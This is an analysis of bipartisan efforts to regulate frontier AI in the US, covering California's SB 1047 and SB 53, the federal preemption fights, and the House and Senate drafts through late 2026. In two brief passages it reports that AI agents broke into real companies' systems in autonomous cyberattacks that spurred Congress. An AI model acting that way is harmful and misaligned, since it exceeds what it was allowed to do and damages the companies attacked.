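Legislators in both parties say they will listen to academics, but the two parties seem to hear from different ones. Furnas and colleagues examined the research that congressional committees and think tanks cite and found that only 5% of the papers were cited on both sides of the party divide, as Tran and colleagues report.

The figure probably overstates the division. A paper that appears in only one document can't count as shared, however neutral it is, and the two sides may work on different subjects. The study also wasn't specifically about AI. Still, someone who wants both parties to believe an agreed item could look for evidence already used by think tanks on both sides, and mention that both have used it.

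Roger Pielke, who studies science policy, drew the distinction between issue advocates and honest brokers that Tran and colleagues applied to public comments. It concerns decisions where the evidence is uncertain and people's values conflict. An issue advocate narrows the options to a particular policy, while an honest broker adds to them.

Suppose a senator asks how the government should check the safety of frontier AI models. An issue advocate might recommend compulsory audits and explain why they work. An honest broker would present audits, voluntary disclosure, legal liability and no new law as options, give the evidence for each and say who would pay. The advocate could be just as honest as the broker, and may know more about audits.

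A joint recommendation from opposing camps is usually advocacy, because the signatories have settled on one option and left out the ones they rejected. It can easily look like an honest broker's work because so many views went into it. A senator who reads a joint recommendation for audits learns that several camps can live with them, but not whether liability would work better.

Even honest brokers have to decide whether a list of options includes a ban on superintelligence or the repeal of existing rules. A reasonable test of the list is whether each option's supporters would accept how it is described.

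### The case against seeking consensus

Agreement on one step can hide disagreement about the next. In 2019 legislators from both parties in Illinois supported a law requiring employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyze their video interviews. Jacobson and colleagues suspect this was a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may have supported the law because it was a light burden and implicitly approved of AI in hiring, while Democrats may have seen it as a first step. Two years later an amendment required some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity, and a group of Republicans voted against it. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, argued that notification alone might give employers cover to use AI without addressing discrimination.

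Seeking consensus also favors weak measures. Suppose five camps decide independently, and each would accept 95% of harmless measures and 80% of useful but demanding ones. All five would agree to 77% of the harmless measures but only 33% of the demanding ones. Each additional camp widens the gap in relative terms. Demanding measures therefore need more luck or better allies to pass, though some do, as Colorado's pause on facial recognition did with votes from both parties.

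Anyone who prefers the current rules can delay changes without winning the argument, by asking for another round of meetings to seek consensus. Kak and Myers West accused the Senate's forums of serving this purpose. Such charges are hard to prove, because people who sincerely want to get the details right will ask for more meetings too. Organizers could limit such delays by setting a date to publish whatever the participants have agreed on, along with the objections.

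These are better arguments against *requiring* consensus than against seeking it. A law that one party passes alone may not survive the next election, and legislators can learn from failed talks where opposition will come from. But waiting for everyone to agree can make agreement less likely. Jacobson and colleagues found that cooperation between the parties on AI became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated and debate moved from general principles to stronger rules.

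## From agreement to law: California and Congress

California and Congress have both tried to write rules for frontier AI companies that people from several camps could accept. California's governor vetoed a demanding bill in 2024 and signed a milder one a year later. Congress has considered a series of proposals since 2025 but had passed none of them as of early December 2026.

### The fight over SB 1047

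State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode AI) and the California arm of Economic Security Project Action. Reason Foundation's *Next steps after the Senate rejected an AI regulation moratorium* describes the bill as imposing strict safety requirements, with civil penalties for developers whose models caused harm. The bill applied only to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

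Engineers were on both sides. Bengio, Hinton and Russell supported the bill, while LeCun and the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng opposed it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it, but more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter in favor. Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed it too. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

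CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that in 2023 OpenAI advocated licenses for powerful models, arguably a stricter rule than anything in SB 1047. A year later OpenAI objected to the bill, arguing that the federal government, not a state, should regulate frontier AI. So the debate over how much to regulate was already mixed up with a debate over who should do it.

The two sides also disagreed about factual questions, such as how many companies the bill would cover within five years. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University and a critic of the bill, expected more than ten, partly because nobody knew how officials would calculate the cost of training a model. Wiener made several concessions, including dropping a proposed state office to oversee the companies. These changes won over some doubters but not Andreessen Horowitz or OpenAI.

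Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

### The governor's experts

Newsom then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, for a report on how California should govern AI. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her startup, so safety advocates had reason to be suspicious of her selection. But her involvement would also make it harder for their opponents to dismiss the report if it supported any of the advocates' proposals.

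The group published a draft in March 2025, received over 60 submissions about it and finished in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists 24 reviewers of the draft, including Bengio, Narayanan and Helen Toner, who disagree about how dangerous AI is. The reviewers' affiliations were less varied. Ten were at Berkeley, Chayes's university, and none listed a frontier AI company, a union or a civil rights group. People from such organizations could still comment on the draft, but scholars wrote the report.

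The report takes no position on any particular bill. It recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish more about their safety practices and outsiders can check what they publish. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend protecting whistleblowers and collecting reports of harm after a model's release. Besides harm that has already happened, they count simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, which matters to safety advocates because they can't point to a past AI catastrophe. The report leaves out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental impact of data centers, so its authors didn't have to agree about either.

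Wiener had meanwhile introduced SB 53, at first a modest bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. In July 2025, a few weeks after the report came out, he added disclosure rules based on its recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after the veto.

| Provision | SB 1047 | Expert report | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish an edited copy | Publish more about safety practices | Large developers publish and follow one |
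| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | A system for reporting harm | Usually within 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits | Third-party evaluation, with legal protection for evaluators | No audits |
| Unreasonably dangerous models | No release | Not among its principles | No rule |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not among its principles | Not required |
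| Penalties | Tied to the cost of training, if a violation caused or threatened harm | Not among its principles | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Who is covered | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Thresholds that officials can revise | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue |

Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 was that it singled out the biggest models. SB 53 does too, and most of its duties fall only on the biggest companies, so that objection doesn't explain why SB 53 was acceptable. But SB 53 requires less of those companies. The state can fine a company for breaking its published safety plan, but the company decides what the plan contains.

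Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Accelerationists "ultimately shrugged and accepted" it, according to Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*. They probably stopped fighting it without changing their minds. In an essay for Second Thoughts, Leicht mentions "vociferous" social media posts that autumn about Anthropic and the new law.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who researches AI risk, explains that a company can comply with the law without disclosing anything useful. His *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) points out that xAI complies with a cursory, general document, and that California has no realistic way to make xAI provide as much detail as its rivals do.

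### The bargain of autumn 2025

Technology companies wanted Congress to stop states from passing such laws. In the summer of 2025, a ban on state AI regulation was their top priority in President Trump's tax bill, and two White House advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, supported it. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

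The ban's opponents had little else in common. Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* lists the conservative Heritage Foundation, children's safety groups, Republican governors, Democrats, technology watchdogs and some technology companies. Leicht thinks this variety made the coalition look stronger than it was. A ban on state laws threatened each group's preferred policy, so they could all oppose it, but they would have had much more trouble agreeing on a law to pass.

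The vote also showed that supporters of preemption would have to offer something in exchange. Republicans needed about seven Democratic senators to pass an ordinary bill, and LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that any new moratorium would have to come with real federal policy. Ball, who had worked in the Trump White House after criticizing SB 1047, published a draft statute called *Be It Enacted*. It would have required developers to disclose their safety practices and barred new AI-specific state laws in certain areas for three years. The disclosure duties would have remained after the ban expired. Leicht describes the proposal as largely a national version of SB 53, the California bill that followed SB 1047.

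Leicht wanted a bigger trade, with deeper safety rules for frontier models and broader preemption. Safety advocates wouldn't risk their alliances for a copy of a law they already had, so the deal would also need something like light government testing before release. Leicht argued that accelerationists and safety advocates should make this trade because both were about to lose influence. Voters care about jobs and children, and politicians would respond with laws that do nothing about catastrophic risk. Safety advocates might hope to attach their own clauses to such laws, but as junior members of a coalition, they couldn't expect their partners to defend those clauses when something had to be cut at the last minute.

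The proposal came up in many private conversations at The Curve in 2025. Nearly everyone Leicht met there would have enacted the deal if they could, but many suspected that the other camp would cheat, and some remembered the fight over SB 1047. Speaking up first was also risky. A safety group that offered to give up state laws would look like a traitor to its allies if the talks failed, and either camp could look desperate if it made an early offer.

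Another, more practical reason for distrust was that preemption could take effect as soon as a law passed, while safety rules would depend on an agency that might write them slowly or badly. One solution would be to delay preemption until the federal rules were working.

The people discussing this bargain were mostly safety advocates and boosters, but many of the state laws they might have traded away mattered more to other people. Leicht suggested handling issues such as child safety in separate federal bills. A parents' group could reasonably object to trading a state law for a promise that Congress would address its issue later.

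Parts of Leicht's forecast now look wrong. Leicht expected the super PAC Leading the Future to scare legislators away from safety groups, but the PAC had setbacks in the 2026 elections. Leicht also doubted that "warning shots" would produce frontier safety policy. Less than a year later, after several AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, Senate leaders were drafting a bill that would let the government block a model's release, though they didn't pass it.

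### The House drafts and the White House offer

Supporters of preemption tried again that winter through the annual defense bill, and failed. IBTimes UK's *Republicans Split Over AI Rules* names Senators Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron Johnson among the Republicans who wanted states to keep their powers. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a federal law. *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, an essay from the safety side, welcomes the decision to go through Congress but objects that the plan overrides state laws "in the most important places" and offers almost nothing to replace them. Republicans in Congress weren't united behind the framework, and Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reports that they disagreed that week about AI's effects on voters and children.

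On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, joined two more members from each party in releasing a more serious offer, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the main terms of the 269-page discussion draft. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. In return, for three years states couldn't enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

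Bullock called the federal half of the draft the best framework anyone had proposed. Some of its disclosure rules were almost word for word the same as SB 53's, but it would let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for what companies publish. It would also give CAISI, the federal office that tests AI models, $100 million a year and the power to license outside auditors. Still, Bullock thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, because its preemption was too broad. It would override several existing state laws and, more importantly, block new ones that states would otherwise pass over the next three years.

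People disagreed about which laws the draft covered. Trahan's office released a document that named a few, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which it described as "federalized". Roll Call noted that the bill itself didn't distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Bullock expected courts to judge a state law by what it does rather than what it is called. The Supreme Court had earlier struck down California's ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law didn't let states do. By the same reasoning, the draft might override a state law about how chatbots treat children if a company could obey that law only by changing how it trained the model.

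Bullock believes most of the safety community would have accepted or tolerated a narrower trade, in which federal rules on catastrophic risk replaced only the state rules on catastrophic risk. The bill was broader, and Bullock wrote that it was a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, called preemption a "generational mistake". Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that unions and consumer advocates also opposed it.

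Even so, the sponsors may have thought their offer included less preemption than their critics saw in it. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* argues that a deal is harder to reach when people disagree about what is being offered.

Meanwhile, the White House was trying a different trade, in which it would support the Kids Online Safety Act, age checks and the NO FAKES Act, which restricts digital copies of real people, and Senator Blackburn would accept some preemption of state AI laws. This offered something to child-safety groups and artists but nothing obvious to safety advocates. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reports that the children's groups were still uneasy about preemption, and that factions within the White House disagreed about how far it should go. IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* reports that the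 House version of the Kids Online Safety Act left out a legal duty for social media platforms to take reasonable steps against harm, and that the Senate wouldn't accept the bill without it.

On July 23 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It dropped much of the earlier draft and focused on disclosure, audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with lighter duties for smaller developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, so it still included preemption. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, including one with disclosure, reporting and audit rules for advanced AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none had reached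 the House floor by mid-September.

### The Senate talks

The most promising negotiation involved only three senators. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, could decide what reached the floor. Ted Cruz chaired the relevant committee, and Amy Klobuchar was the leading Democrat. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) says Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic spurred them on. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that AI companies and advocacy groups had both commented on the draft before it was public. OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked Congress for "meaningful action over policy perfection".

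The draft would have gone further than SB 1047. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and the company could appeal in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

Cruz and Klobuchar described the bill differently in public. Cruz wrote about catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, leaving out the cyberattacks that had alarmed Congress that summer. Klobuchar wrote about risks from AI systems generally and insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. According to Stan, the main dispute was over who should run those tests. Gold (2026) reported more generally, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, that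 negotiators disagreed about how far the law should go.

Some members of Congress made their own proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Representative Ro Khanna wanted the government to certify new models and set up a new agency. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed that AI companies install a "kill switch" that they would control themselves. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Kennedy told Semafor anything larger would be "impossible" before the election. SB 1047 had also included the ability to shut down a model.

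On September 16, twenty organizations and five individuals sent the Senate a letter, which ARI (2026) published. They described three demands as a minimum:

1. The government, not the companies, must set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
2. Independent evaluation of models must be mandatory.
3. Federal law must be a floor, so that states can go further.

All three groups behind SB 1047 signed, one of them through its national organization. So did Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Knowledge (which had criticized the Senate's AI forums) and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Daniel Kokotajlo signed as an individual. Safety advocates had allied with consumer, family and good-government groups. No frontier AI company, union, civil rights organization or prominent booster signed.

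A few weeks before the joint letter, ARI said on its own, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, that it was prepared to accept narrow preemption once Congress had enacted and implemented strong federal rules. It also wanted a clear procedure for stopping the release of a dangerous model. The joint letter mentions neither, possibly because some of ARI's new partners care less about frontier models and more about existing state laws. If so, adding allies made ARI less flexible on preemption, which the senators needed to negotiate.

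By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that a committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Newsquawk relayed a report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold. If that's right, Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, helped delay a federal law, though it may have been holding out for either a stronger or a weaker bill.

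### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. They could then bring up a bill closer to what the coalition asked for, but President Trump would have to sign it, or two-thirds of each house would have to vote to override his veto. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not an end to differing state laws.

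The old bargain is therefore still available, with the two parties' roles partly reversed. Democrats no longer need Republican leaders to schedule a vote, but they may need to offer preemption to get a bill signed. Preemption would be a bigger concession than in 2025 because it would cancel more state law. New York's and Illinois's frontier AI laws take effect at the start of 2027, and Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. Blackburn, who was trying to trade preemption for online safety laws, ran for governor of Tennessee and won't be in the new Senate.

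### Whether transparency was popular or just cheap

Transparency rules appeared in SB 1047, the California report, SB 53, Ball's draft and both House proposals. They had support from every camp, and they required little new work from companies because most already published something similar. Either fact could explain why the rules survived.

Outside audits help separate the two explanations, because they are also popular but cost companies more. Nearly everyone in the GovAI survey supported them, as did Narayanan, Kokotajlo and their co-authors in the joint essay. SB 1047 required them. A summer 2025 version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but California's legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. If popularity among experts were enough, legislators should have kept it.

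Illinois passed an audit requirement in 2026, which suggests that cost doesn't always keep such requirements from becoming law. But Illinois lets companies choose and pay their auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by being as little trouble as possible, so the requirement that passed may be cheap for companies to meet.

Expense may not be the companies' main concern, though, since a company with billions in revenue can afford even a thorough audit. Giving up the final decision about a model is harder, and none of the transparency rules requires that. A company that publishes a safety plan still decides what counts as safe. The September letter called for the government to make that decision, and the Senate negotiators couldn't agree on who should run the tests. Whistleblower protection is harder to explain, because it can badly embarrass a company and still became law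 in California. But it doesn't give outsiders control over a release either.

Transparency requirements were probably in every draft because they had broad support, and companies probably accepted them because they left companies in charge. By September 2026, these requirements no longer satisfied safety advocates, and the coalition told senators that disclosure would keep falling short without binding standards.

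### Why California passed a law and Congress didn't

SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same author and went to the same governor under the same party, so one-party control can't explain why one failed and the other passed. SB 53 demanded much less, and it followed a report that Newsom had commissioned, so vetoing it would have meant rejecting the advice of experts he had chosen. It is hard to say which difference mattered more, but New York and Illinois later adopted substantially identical transparency rules without commissioning their own reports. They could copy California's text, so the California report may have helped them indirectly. Still, I know of no evidence that a bill as strict as SB 1047 would have passed with the report behind it.

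Nobody in Washington was in Newsom's position. Trump could sign or veto a bill, but the White House was divided over preemption. In June, one person interviewed for Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* thought a framework could pass if Trump endorsed it and silenced critics such as Steve Bannon, but that didn't happen.

The make-up of the drafting group seems to have mattered less than one might expect. A fairly uniform group of scholars wrote California's report. The Great American AI Act had three sponsors from each party, but critics on the left and in the safety movement still rejected it. The Senate talks even included the majority leader. A balanced drafting group doesn't help much if people outside it stand to lose something they already have.

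Party control helps explain the difference between the states and Congress. Democrats held the governorship and the legislature in California, New York and Illinois when those states passed their laws. Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2025 and 2026, but they needed Democratic votes in the Senate and were divided among themselves.

All the federal attempts had one more thing in common, which is that they would have overridden state laws:

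| Attempt | Who negotiated | Offered in return for preemption | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Republican leaders, with technology companies' support | Almost nothing | Opposition from both parties |
| Private bargain, autumn 2025 | Safety advocates and accelerationists | Frontier safety rules | Distrust |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Six House members | Disclosure, audits and a stronger CAISI | Breadth of preemption |
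| White House offer, June 2026 | White House and Senator Blackburn | Online safety laws | Breadth of preemption and platforms' duties |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | House members of both parties | Disclosure, audits and incident reports | No floor vote by mid-September |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Three senators, with comments from companies and advocates | A duty of care and power to block releases | Who tests models, and how far to go |

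Compromise is riskier when a federal bill preempts state law, because preemption is hard to undo. Someone who thought SB 53 was too weak could accept it and propose a stronger bill the next year. Under the Great American AI Act, states would have had to wait three years, during which AI might change a great deal. Preemption also draws people with no interest in frontier models into the debate, since anyone who has won a state law on chatbots or deepfakes has to check whether the federal bill would override it.

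Preemption can't be the whole explanation, because the Senate talks also got stuck on testing. Removing preemption might not help, since it is the main thing boosters and many Republicans get from a deal. Congress could find out whether it would help by voting on the FRONTIER Act's safety duties with no preemption clause, or with one that takes effect only when the federal rules do.
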